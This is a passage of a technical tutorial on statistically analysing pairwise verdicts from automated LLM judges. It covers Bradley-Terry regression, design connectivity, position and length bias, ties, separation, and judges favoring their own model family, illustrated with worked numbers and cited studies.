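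With three models and four temperatures, a regression that has only model and temperature effects makes a strong assumption, because it uses five coefficients to describe 12 candidates that could differ in 11 independent ways. Interactions between model and temperature can supply the other six coefficients. BradleyTerry2 can instead include a random term for each candidate to account for differences the predictors don't explain. In its example of lizard fights, longer lizards tended to win, but the unexplained differences between lizards had a standard deviation of 1.13 log-odds, so body length alone was a poor predictor. The package's guide adds that allowing for such differences gives larger and more realistic standard errors.

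### When candidates have met different opponents

Raw win rates are only comparable if the candidates faced similar opposition. Suppose the evaluator of M and N can afford just three of the six pairings, with 1,000 verdicts each and the orders balanced. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the judge has no position effect and the results match the table:

- M at high temperature beats N at low temperature 622 times.
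- M at low temperature beats N at high temperature 587 times.
- N at high temperature beats N at low temperature 562 times.

The regression gives M a higher score at low temperature (0.60) than at high temperature (0.50), although M's win rate is lower at low temperature (59% versus 62%). The scores reverse the order because M's low-temperature stories were compared with stronger stories, those N wrote at high temperature. M's low-temperature score is its lead of 0.35 over N at high temperature plus the 0.25 that N gains from high temperature.

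Indirect comparisons are less precise. The difference of 0.10 depends on three estimates, and its standard error is about 0.11 even if all the verdicts are independent. Comparing M's two temperatures directly 1,000 times would reduce that to 0.06. The regression can correct for an uneven schedule, but here there are too few comparisons to show which temperature works better for M.

Fitted ratings and raw win rates can also disagree in published rankings. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence, and an automated judge compared their answers in both orders. A set of reference hypotheses drawn from expert reports took part as an anonymous competitor. It came fourth on the fitted ratings, but two models below it had higher win rates (58.2% and 59.1%, against 57.8%). This may be because the overall rating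 averages separate ratings for six subject areas while the win rate pools all the matchups, rather than because of uneven opposition.

### What the design must contain

In a comparison graph, each candidate is a dot, and a line joins any two candidates that the judge has compared. The regression can rank all the candidates only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins every dot to every other. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, credits this condition to the mathematician Lester Ford, who pointed out in 1957 that there is no basis for rating two groups against each other if no member of one ever meets a member of the other.

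A reasonable-looking experiment can break this rule. Suppose an evaluator interested mainly in temperature compares M at high temperature with M at low temperature, and does the same for N. The evaluator can then estimate both temperature effects, −0.10 and 0.25, and therefore the interaction of −0.35, but not whether M writes better than N. Both texts in every row come from the same model, so the model column is all zeros, and a coefficient of 0.60 fits the verdicts as well as −5 does. More verdicts of the same kind wouldn't help, but adding one more pairing, such as M against N at low temperature, would connect the graph.

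Software doesn't always make this failure obvious. Some programs drop the empty column, which alerts the evaluator. But a program that pulls uncertain coefficients toward zero will report a model effect of 0, which a reader could easily take to mean that the models are equally good. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) automatically check that the graph is connected before fitting a model that also estimates each judge's sensitivity.

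Models and settings must also vary separately. If M always ran at high temperature and N always at low, the evaluator would learn that M's stories lead by 0.50, but couldn't divide that lead between the model and the temperature. The evaluator also can't give each of the four candidates a free score and then add model and temperature effects, because four candidates have only three independent differences between them, and their scores already account for all three. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that comparisons can't separate a free score from the effect of a feature that is fixed for each text, such as its length, but can isolate the effect of position, because the same text can appear in either slot.

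Estimating the position effect adds a requirement to the design. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that the scores and the position effect can both be recovered if and only if the graph is connected and at least one cycle passes a test. A cycle is a chain of comparisons that leads from one candidate to the next and back to the start. To test it, you go around it once, adding 1 for each step where the candidate you are leaving was in the first slot and subtracting 1 for each step where it was in the second. The cycle passes if the total isn't zero.

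The shortest cycle that passes is a single pair shown in both orders. The step from A to B uses the comparison with A first and adds 1, and the step back to A uses the comparison with B first and adds another 1.

The regression can also separate position from quality when three models are compared in a triangle, even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose A, B and C write equally well, the position effect is 0.4, and the evaluator shows A before B, B before C, and A before C. The first slot then leads by 0.4 in all three pairings. If quality alone caused those leads, A's lead over B and B's lead over C would add up to a lead of 0.8 for A over C. Since A leads C by only 0.4, the only solution that fits all three pairings is equal scores and a position effect of 0.4. But this calculation assumes that score differences add up exactly, so cyclic preferences could be mistaken for position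 bias. Showing each pair in both orders measures the position effect directly.

A popular design fails the test: if every candidate is compared only with a baseline that is always in the first slot, all the cycles cancel, and the regression can't separate the position effect from the baseline's score. The evaluator can still rank the other candidates against one another, because position affects them all equally, but can't tell whether any of them is better than the baseline.

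A few swaps may be enough to correct an unbalanced design. Cai and colleagues tested this on three sets of chatbot comparisons, using five order-sensitive judges and swapping the usual order only 5% of the time. A pooled fit that ignored both the order and the judge's identity became much worse at predicting human preferences, while fits that included a position effect for each judge remained stable.

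### Ties

A regression with a position effect does not require turning inconsistent pairs into ties. If the judge picks the first slot both times, the two rows stay unchanged and contribute to the estimate of b. Ties are a problem only when the judge is allowed to declare them.

The simplest way to handle ties is to count each one as half a win for both candidates. Butler and Whelan note that this breaks the model's assumption that every comparison has a winner, but can work well when the aim is to estimate strengths rather than the probabilities of particular results. Other models treat a tie as a third outcome.

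Davidson's model, from 1970, sets the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie in the ratio πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ), where ν measures how readily the judge declares ties. Ties are most likely between equal candidates, and the comparisons that produce a winner follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Hunter explains that the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, describes a judge who estimates the difference between two candidates with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is smaller than a threshold.

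The choice makes little difference when ties are rare. Earlier, A won 112 comparisons, tied 12 and lost 76. Suppose that a more hesitant judge halves the wins and losses and declares 106 ties. Ignoring position, the three methods give these leads for A in log-odds:

| Method | 112 wins, 12 ties, 76 losses | 56 wins, 106 ties, 38 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Half wins | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.37 | 0.25 |
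| Davidson | 0.39 | 0.39 |

For a single pairing, Davidson's estimate depends only on the ratio of wins to losses, and extra ties only raise ν. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) objects that the number of draws between two players is relevant to the gap between them. The half-win estimate does shrink as ties increase, but it therefore cannot distinguish a hesitant judge from evenly matched candidates.

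The right choice depends partly on why ties occur. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three datasets of comparisons by human users, in which 30% to 40% of the results were draws. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones, but they had little connection to how close the two models' ratings were. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of the results by an average of 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system.

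This is a reason to be wary of treating every tie as proof of equality. Ties are still informative, since the judge in Sood's data gave equal scores to most pairs when the opponent was a clone of the baseline. Tang and colleagues also found fewer draws on highly subjective questions, so ties may matter less for fiction.

According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), counting each tie as half a win ranks the candidates in the same order as Davidson's model if every pair of candidates meets equally often. The gaps between candidates can still differ. If some pairs meet more often than others, the order may differ too, so it is worth trying both methods.

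Using a single ν, as Davidson does, also assumes that all candidates are equally prone to ties. Butler and Whelan describe a version with a separate tie parameter for each competitor, prompted by evidence that some chess players draw more often than others even after accounting for their opponents. Stories generated by one model at two temperatures may well tie more often than stories from two different models.

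### Candidates that win every comparison

Suppose a candidate wins all 20 of its comparisons. If its score is 3 higher than its opponent's, that result is 38% likely. At 5 higher it is 87% likely, and at 10 higher it is almost certain. The fit keeps improving as the candidate's score rises, so there is no finite best estimate, a problem statisticians call separation.

The estimates can be infinite even when no single candidate is unbeaten. Ford showed that they are finite only if the candidates cannot be divided into two groups where one group won every comparison against the other. If three strong models always beat three weak ones, the estimates would not be finite, even if the results within each group were mixed. Cai and colleagues ran into the problem with 20 chatbots and small samples of human verdicts. Of the sample sizes they tried, 800 comparisons was the smallest at which every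 sample produced finite estimates.

Software often stops at some large number and prints it like an ordinary result. In the BradleyTerry2 guide, one lizard has an estimated score of 36.7 with a standard error of about 39 million, which is typical of separation. The large score suggests that this lizard never lost a fight in the data, but its p-value is 1.0000, so a reader who looked only at p-values would see no evidence that it was unusual.

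The usual fix is to penalize extreme scores. BradleyTerry2 offers a bias-reduced fit, based on David Firth's 1993 method, that always gives finite estimates. For 20 wins out of 20, it amounts to adding half a win and half a loss, which gives a score of 3.7 and a win probability of 98%. With plenty of data, the penalty has almost no effect. In the journal example, the largest change in any score is from −2.949 to −2.944.

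A Bayesian analysis does the same thing with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. A normal prior centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which Dubois and colleagues use for most of their effects, would give the unbeaten candidate a most probable score of 2.1 and a win probability of 89%. The difference between 98% and 89% comes entirely from the penalty, since both estimates use the same 20 wins. In such cases, the evaluator should report the raw count beside the estimate. For 20 wins in 20 comparisons, a conventional 95% interval is 83% to 100%.

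### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, combine most of these pieces in a Bayesian framework for studying candidates and judges together. Their paper follows a fictional researcher called Florence, who compares three language models in pairs using her own judgments and those of an automated judge. The log-odds that a judge picks the first-listed model are the sum of:

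- an intercept;
- an effect for each pair of models, such as A against B;
- an effect for each judge;
- a term for the difference in length, which can vary by judge.

The pair effects replace the scores of the Bradley-Terry model. Three models have three pair effects but only two independent score differences, and the extra parameter allows for cyclic preferences. With a separate effect for every pair, a triangle of one-way comparisons is no longer enough to estimate the position effect, so the evaluator has to show at least one pair in both orders.

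The judge effects measure each judge's tendency to pick whichever model comes first in the data table. If the table lists the models alphabetically but the judge sees them in random order, these effects don't reflect display position. An evaluator should either list the texts in the order the judge saw them or add a column that records that order.

The analysis gives a range of plausible values for each effect rather than a single best value. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, a short introduction to the framework, recommends this approach because evaluation data are often noisy or limited. The range also helps the evaluator decide whether an effect is too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating an effect as negligible if its whole range falls between −0.18 and 0.18 log-odds, which corresponds to win rates from 45.5% to 54.5%. The effect of temperature on model M, −0.10, is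 within those limits, but even with 1,000 independent verdicts its range would run from about −0.22 to 0.02, so the evaluator couldn't rule out an effect stronger than −0.18.

The examples in the paper and in a later version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, all use simulated data. Simulations are a good way to check that an analysis can recover effects built into the data, but they can't show that real judges' effects add up in log-odds, as the model assumes. An evaluator can partly check this assumption by comparing the fitted win probabilities with the actual win rates for each pairing in each order. If a candidate wins far more often against one opponent than its score predicts, the scores don't fully describe how the candidates compare.

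## Is averaging the two orders enough?

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders gives two equally good texts a win rate of 50%, however strongly the judge favors one slot. But if one text is better, the averaged win rate understates its lead, and the error grows with the position effect.

Suppose text A is better than text B by 1 log-odds, so that a judge with no position effect would pick it 73% of the time. Another judge responds to quality in the same way, but picks the first of two equally good texts 90% of the time. This judge picks A 96% of the time when A comes first and 23% of the time when A is second, for an average of 60%. An evaluator who looked only at the averages, 73% and 60%, would conclude that the biased judge saw much less difference between the texts.

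### How much of the difference survives

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out the size of this error. Their model gives each judge a sensitivity, γ, which is how strongly the judge's log-odds respond to a given difference in quality. If A is better than B by x and the position effect is b, the log-odds that A wins are γx + b from the first slot and γx − b from the second. With σ for the logistic function, A's averaged win rate is:

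m(x) = ½[σ(γx + b) + σ(γx − b)]

This is the average of two identical S-shaped curves, one shifted left and the other right. When the texts are equally good, x is 0 and the two terms are σ(b) and σ(−b). These add to 1, so the average is 50%.

The slope of m(x) at that point shows how strongly the averaged win rate responds to quality. A logistic curve has a slope of σ(1 − σ), which is steepest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%. Both shifted curves have the same slope at x = 0, so m(x) rises at a rate of γσ(b)(1 − σ(b)). Dividing by m(1 − m), which is ¼ here, converts this to log-odds:

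slope of the averaged log-odds = 4γσ(b)(1 − σ(b))

Let D be the judge's net preference for the first slot between equally good texts, meaning the share of times it picks the first minus the share of times it picks the second. Then σ(b) = (1 + D)/2, and the slope becomes:

γ(1 + D)(1 − D) = γ(1 − D²)

| How often the judge picks the first of two equal texts | Position effect | D | Share of the slope that remains |
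|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.2 | 96% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.4 | 84% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.6 | 64% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 4% |

Because D is squared, a mild position effect biases the average only slightly, and which slot the judge favors doesn't matter. In the running example of 100 swapped pairs, the position effect of 0.417 gives a D of about 0.205. A's averaged win rate of 58% is 0.323 in log-odds, about 96% of the regression estimate of 0.337.

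The formula is exact only at equal quality, and averaging shrinks wide gaps proportionally less. For the judge that picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time, averaging turns a gap of 1 log-odds into 0.39 and a gap of 5 into 3.5. But Liu and colleagues prove that if the judge has any position effect, a single slope fitted to averaged verdicts is always below the judge's true sensitivity, whatever the mix of quality gaps.

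### Why the average changes the effect

The cause is noncollapsibility, a general property of logistic models. Averaging over one influence on the outcome changes the apparent size of another, even when the two are unrelated. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an example in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds of some outcome by 10. The patients also differ widely in another characteristic that affects the outcome. When outcomes are averaged over all patients, the treatment appears to multiply the odds by only about 1.6, even though it was randomly assigned.

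The averaged effect is small because the outcome was already almost certain or almost impossible for most of these patients, so the treatment could barely change their probabilities. Similarly, when a judge is strongly biased, the slot nearly determines each verdict, so quality can barely change it.

*Rothman diagrams* (2023) points out that this kind of averaging shrinks an effect toward zero but never reverses its sign. Cai and colleagues prove the same for position, showing that under the model, a text's averaged win rate is above 50% exactly when its score is higher than its opponent's.

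Cai and colleagues also show that the error comes from averaging probabilities. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes the position effect completely, and the 0.337 in the earlier hand calculation is this average. A's odds of winning are 2.13 in the first slot (68 to 32) and 0.92 in the second (48 to 52). Averaging the log-odds gives odds of 1.40, the square root of the two odds' product, while averaging the win rates gives 58%, or odds of 1.38. Averaging log-odds requires win rates from a batch of comparisons, because a single verdict is a win or a loss and has infinite log-odds.

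Removing the position effect corrects the size of the estimate but doesn't recover the information lost to the bias. If a judge picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time, each of its verdicts carries about 36% as much information about a small quality gap as a verdict from an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity, so the evaluator would need about 2.8 times as many verdicts for the same precision.

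### Position effects within and across pairs

The position effect of 0.417 in the running example is itself an average over 100 pairs with different quality gaps, so it is also too small as a measure of what the slot does to the verdict on two particular texts. The inconsistent pairs give a better estimate. Let x now be one pair's quality gap in the judge's log-odds, and suppose that the two verdicts are independent once the texts are fixed. A's odds of winning are then e^(x+b) from the first slot and e^(x−b) from the second, which gives:

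P(the first slot wins twice) / P(the second slot wins twice) = e^(x+b) / e^(x−b) = e^(2b)

The quality gap cancels, so the ratio is the same for every pair. The first slot won both comparisons in 30 pairs and the second slot won both in 10, so e^(2b) is 3 and b is half the logarithm of 3, or 0.549. This judge would pick the first of two equally good texts about 63% of the time, compared with 60% if b were 0.417.

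The general version of this method is conditional logistic regression, which allows each pair its own intercept to absorb the difference in quality between its two texts. *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software* (2026) explains that the standard method makes no use of pairs whose two outcomes agree, which here are the pairs where the same text wins in both orders.

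Medical trials run at several hospitals raise the same issue, because an analyst can compare a treated patient with an untreated one from the same hospital or from any hospital. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* notes that the comparison across hospitals usually gives a smaller effect, and that the difference grows as patients at the same hospital become more alike. In order-swapped comparisons, each pair of texts corresponds to a hospital. The estimate across pairs falls further below the estimate within pairs when the quality gap varies more from pair to pair.

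Variation between pairs also shrinks A's lead. If the quality gaps in the example follow a bell curve, the four counts imply that A leads by about 0.44 log-odds in a typical pair, compared with 0.337 across all pairs. Both figures are valid. The 0.337 figure corresponds to the share of comparisons A would win without position bias, while 0.44 describes how strongly the judge prefers A's text in a typical pair.

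The within-pair estimate depends on assumptions that real judges may not meet. It assumes that the position effect is the same for every pair. *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies* (2012) shows that when such an effect varies, the method estimates a weighted average. The independence assumption is also doubtful for a judge that repeats the same contradictory choices whenever it sees a pair, as GPT-4.1 mini seemed to do with poems.

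The estimated position effect is infinite if every reversal favors the same slot, as all 28 of GPT-5.1's did on the student writing. Liu and colleagues use Firth's correction for such cases. Here the correction would add half a reversal to each slot's count and give GPT-5.1 a position effect of about −2.0.

### The evidence from real judges

OSCAR (Order-aware Sensitivity Correction for AI Rankings) extends the usual regression with a sensitivity for each judge, position and length effects, and a term for texts from the judge's own model family. Liu and colleagues tested it on 65,208 verdicts that Xu, Tan and colleagues had released with their judge-aware ranking framework. In the largest of the four datasets, 18 judges compared 45 models' answers to 990 questions.

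On 594 of those questions, the team estimated the candidates' scores and used swapped pairs to estimate each judge's position effect. On another 198 questions, they estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, with and without the position effect. Including the position effect raised the estimated sensitivity of 14 of the 15 judges in the analysis. For Llama-4-Scout, which strongly favored the second slot, the estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Across the judges, the ratio of the two estimates followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

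That match shows that the formula is accurate for the quality gaps in real data, but it can't show that the adjusted sensitivities are right. Both sensitivities come from the same verdicts, and the adjusted one uses the same position effect as the prediction. If the orders are balanced and the quality gaps are small, the ratio comes out near 1 − D² almost regardless of how the judge behaves. The test also leaves out the three judges with the strongest position effects, because at least one of the two estimates for each was zero.

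In a separate analysis of swapped pairs, Liu and colleagues averaged the verdicts from the two orders, fitted the model to the averages, and compared the sensitivities with the position-adjusted ones. The median ratio of averaged to adjusted sensitivity for the same 15 judges was 0.93. The ratio was 0.71 for gemma-3n-E4B and 0.54 for Llama-4-Scout. Averaging therefore reduced apparent sensitivity only slightly for most judges, but nearly halved it for Llama-4-Scout.

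Including position also reduced log loss on new prompts by 14% to 23% across the four datasets. Log loss measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual outcomes. Much of that gain is expected, since knowing which slot a judge favors helps predict its verdicts. Predicting human votes is a harder test, and log loss there fell by only about 1.5%, from 0.569 to 0.560.

On MT-Bench, the model without position effects ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding position effects reversed the two, and the order of all six candidates then matched a ranking based on 1,689 human votes. This is encouraging, but the only change was a swap between two adjacent candidates.

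The comparisons of log loss and MT-Bench rankings provide little evidence about averaging, because the model without position used the verdicts as recorded, whether or not both orders were equally common. Uneven orders cause a larger error than balanced ones. In one of Liu and colleagues' calculations, a judge has a true sensitivity of 1 and a position effect of 1. The fitted sensitivity would be about 0.8 with balanced orders, but 0.53 when the better text comes first only 40% of the time.

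The same applies to their simulations, in which the wordier text usually came first. With 10,000 verdicts from five simulated judges, the typical error in sensitivity was 0.19 with no bias terms, 0.046 with a position term and 0.038 with the full model. The full model picked the best of eight candidates in 96 of 100 runs. These results show that the method can recover known effects when its assumptions hold, but not how much it improves on balanced orders.

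### Averaged verdicts and the Bradley-Terry model

Averaging also breaks the Bradley-Terry model's rule that score differences add up, because it shrinks small gaps by a larger proportion than wide ones. Suppose A leads B by 1 log-odds and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. For the judge that picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time, averaging shrinks the two gaps of 1 to 0.39 each and the gap of 2 to 0.93. The two smaller gaps now add up to only 0.78, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

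Cai and colleagues prove that this is true in general. If the judge has a position effect and at least three candidates have all been compared with one another, no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce the averaged win rates exactly, except by coincidence. They add that the best approximation may still be close. Here, adding the two smaller gaps predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, and the averaged win rate is 72%. With the running example's position effect, the mismatch is only about 0.01 log-odds. For most judges, the mismatch will matter much less than the shrinkage.

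### When averaging is good enough

Averaging is enough to decide which of two candidates the judge prefers, because it preserves the sign of the difference. If the model holds, it also preserves one judge's ranking when every candidate is compared with the same opponents equally often in both orders. For a judge that picks the first of two equal texts no more than 60% of the time, the loss is at most about 4%.

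Averaging can mislead when the size of an effect matters. Suppose a new prompt gives a candidate an advantage of 0.4 log-odds, which is a 60% win rate with an unbiased judge. With a judge that picks the same position 90% of the time when the texts are equally good, the averaged win rate is just under 54%, or 0.15 log-odds. That is below the 0.18 limit that the UK AI Security Institute's framework suggests for a negligible effect. An evaluator who tried the same prompt with both judges could easily mistake a difference in position bias for a disagreement about the writing.

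Averaging the two orders is least adequate for comparing judges. Some ranking methods give less weight to judges with low sensitivity, and an evaluator may drop them. On three of the four datasets, Liu and colleagues found that including position changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity. On one of them, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20. They conclude that low estimated sensitivity alone doesn't show that a judge is unreliable. A strongly biased judge still provides less information per verdict, so there is a case for giving it less weight even after adjusting for position.

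*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a Bradley-Terry model with an order term over average win rates, on the grounds that a candidate's estimated ability shouldn't depend on which judge assessed it. Researchers who study human perception often ask people which of two sounds or lights is stronger and pool the answers from both orders. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) took a similar view to the 2026 paper in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*. They call such pooled data "uninterpretable" when order affects the answers, and they model each order separately.

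Human experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that position only adds a constant to the log-odds. *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people compared a fixed standard with a varying stimulus. People usually detected smaller differences when the standard came first, so order changed their sensitivity as well as their bias. A language model reading two stories may behave differently, but a baseline that appears in every comparison resembles the fixed standard. An evaluator using such a baseline can check for this effect by estimating the judge's sensitivity separately for each order. If the two estimates clearly differ, a single position effect doesn't fully correct for order.

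## Which features besides quality sway the judge, and can the regression remove them?

Averaging the verdicts from both orders offsets position bias because each text appears once in each position. A text's length, formatting and source model family are the same in both orders, so they bias both verdicts in the same direction and averaging can't cancel their effect. To remove their influence, an evaluator has to measure each feature and include it as a variable in the regression.

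### Adjusting for length

The best-known length adjustment comes from a benchmark called AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo, as the automated judge, compared each candidate's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a fixed baseline, which was also GPT-4 Turbo. Longer answers tended to win. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the candidate's answers were as long as the baseline's. (This is a Stanford team, unconnected with the Dubois behind the UK AI Security Institute's framework.) Their model expresses the log-odds that candidate m beats baseline b on prompt x as a sum of three terms:

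log-odds(m wins) = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / SD) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

- The first term is the difference between the two models' general scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- In the second term, ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and SD is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh is steep near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length counts for less once an answer is already much longer. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge rewards length in this pairing.
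- In the third term, γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt, and ψₘ − ψ_b is the difference in how strongly the two models respond to it.

Suppose m's general score is 0.2 higher than the baseline's, φ is 0.8 and the prompt term is zero. If m's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and m has a 69% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero leaves log-odds of 0.2, or a 55% chance of winning. The length-controlled win rate averages this second probability over all prompts. It is counterfactual, because the judge saw the answers at their actual lengths.

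The length term has to change sign when m and b trade places. If m has a 69% chance of beating b, then b must have a 31% chance of beating m, so the total log-odds must go from 0.81 to −0.81. Using the difference in length does this, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A term for the length of m's answer alone would break this rule, and a candidate compared with itself would no longer have a 50% win rate.

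To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows each win rate before and after length control:

| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
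| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

Measured in log-odds, length control removed 78% of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and verbose answers, but only 42% for each of the other two models. The remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful, or length bias that the formula missed.

Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is evidence that the judge's bias toward long answers was stronger than the voters'. It doesn't show that the adjusted win rate measures quality alone, because length influences the voters too.

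The regression can also attribute losses to length when they have another cause. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple length adjustment raised it to 25.9%, because the bad answers were all short and the regression attributed their losses to length. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the figure to 12.2%. The same error can occur without deliberate manipulation if a model sometimes refuses a prompt or stops after one line, so it is better to count those failures separately.

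### Style control and length matching

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the same idea to human votes. They added four columns to the Bradley-Terry regression, for the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each column contains the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens (word pieces) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

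Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The formatting columns are of little use for fiction, where headers and lists are rare. An evaluator could count paragraphs or lines of dialogue instead, but a reader may well consider those part of the story's quality.

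Both adjustments estimate what would happen at equal length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) instead compared answers of roughly equal length in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five baseline answers to each question, which GPT-4 wrote to fit length bands from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a candidate's answer with the baseline from the same band.

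The team tested three instructions to GPT-4, one asking for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and a "quality" prompt asking for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. Human readers compared the answers too:

| Instruction | Judge, ordinary baseline | Judge, length-controlled | Judge, matched baseline | Readers, ordinary baseline | Readers, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
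| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Quality | 70.2% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because the length-controlled figures differ by up to 24 percentage points from readers' choices against the ordinary baseline. That comparison isn't fair, because the readers saw answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled figures estimate results at equal length. Readers' choices against the matched baseline are a better standard, and the gaps are then about 6, 2 and 10 points. Length control still overcorrected for the quality prompt, since it removed the whole advantage even though readers preferred those answers 59% of the time at similar lengths.

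The judge came within about a point of the readers when the lengths matched. However, GPT-4 wrote new baselines to a set word count for the matched comparison, and these may be better or worse than its ordinary answers. The length bands are also wide enough to pair a 210-word answer with a 390-word one.

Judges don't always reward length for its own sake. When Hu and colleagues pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times, its win rate fell below 50%.

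### Total effect and effect at equal length

A generation setting may improve stories partly by making them longer. Suppose a larger reasoning budget lets a model plan an extra scene, its stories about the piano tuner grow from 400 words to 600, and the judge prefers the longer stories. Some of that preference may be for length alone, but some may be for the extra scene. Adjusting for length would remove part of the preference for the scene too.

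The setting's total effect is the difference it makes to the win rate when the lengths are left as they are. Its effect at equal length is the difference that would remain if the stories were equally long. In Hu and colleagues' data, the quality prompt's win rate with the automated judge is 70% with lengths left as they are and 58% at equal length. In log-odds, its advantage falls from 0.86 to 0.32. With the readers, the advantage falls less, from 0.69 to 0.36.

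An evaluator should report both the total effect and the effect at equal length, along with the average length of each candidate's texts. Someone choosing a setting for a story-writing service mostly needs the total effect, because readers will get the stories at the length the model writes them. The effect at equal length better shows whether a setting has improved the prose or only produced more of it. If the prompt asks for 500 words, a text that runs far over also fails to follow instructions, and a judge that rewards the extra length is making a mistake.

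To estimate both, the evaluator can fit the regression with and without a length column. A convenient column is the logarithm of the ratio of the first text's length to the second's, which is zero at equal length and changes sign under a swap. The two fits' predicted win rates are easier to compare than their coefficients, which noncollapsibility can shift.

The total effect needs fewer assumptions than the effect at equal length, because the evaluator decides which setting produces each text. Length is outside the evaluator's control, so the effect at equal length is correct only if nothing else makes a text both longer and better. Li and colleagues warn about this, giving the example of an answer that is longer and better because it explains its reasoning. A good plot idea could likewise make a story both longer and better.

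The length coefficient comes mainly from differences in length between pairs of texts by the same two candidates. If one candidate's stories are always about twice as long as the other's, the data contain no pairs of equal length, and the adjusted figure is an extrapolation. Giving both candidates a strict word limit would avoid this, but it would test them in a different setting.

Some evidence suggests that judges and readers both favor detailed stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people and an automated judge rated 200 short stories, half of them by language models, on 11 qualities. The judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to its ratings for elaboration. People's creativity ratings were also related to elaboration, but more strongly to qualities such as novelty and surprise.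 Adjusting for length would therefore remove more from this judge's creativity ratings than from the readers'.

### Favoritism toward the judge's own family

Automated judges may also favor text from their own model family. The raw win rate is a poor test of this because the judge's family may write better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by having judges from four open model families compare answers from all four. The design used 194 prompts, six pairings of families, both answer orders and four judges, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. The answers from each judge's family came from a different model, so no judge saw its own.

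The obvious calculation asks how much more often a judge picks its own family than it picks the others. The team instead held the candidate fixed and asked whether its own family's judge picked it more often than the other three judges did:

| Family | Win rate with own family's judge | Average win rate with the other three judges | Average win rate own judge gives other families |
|---|---|---|---|
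| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 50.1% |

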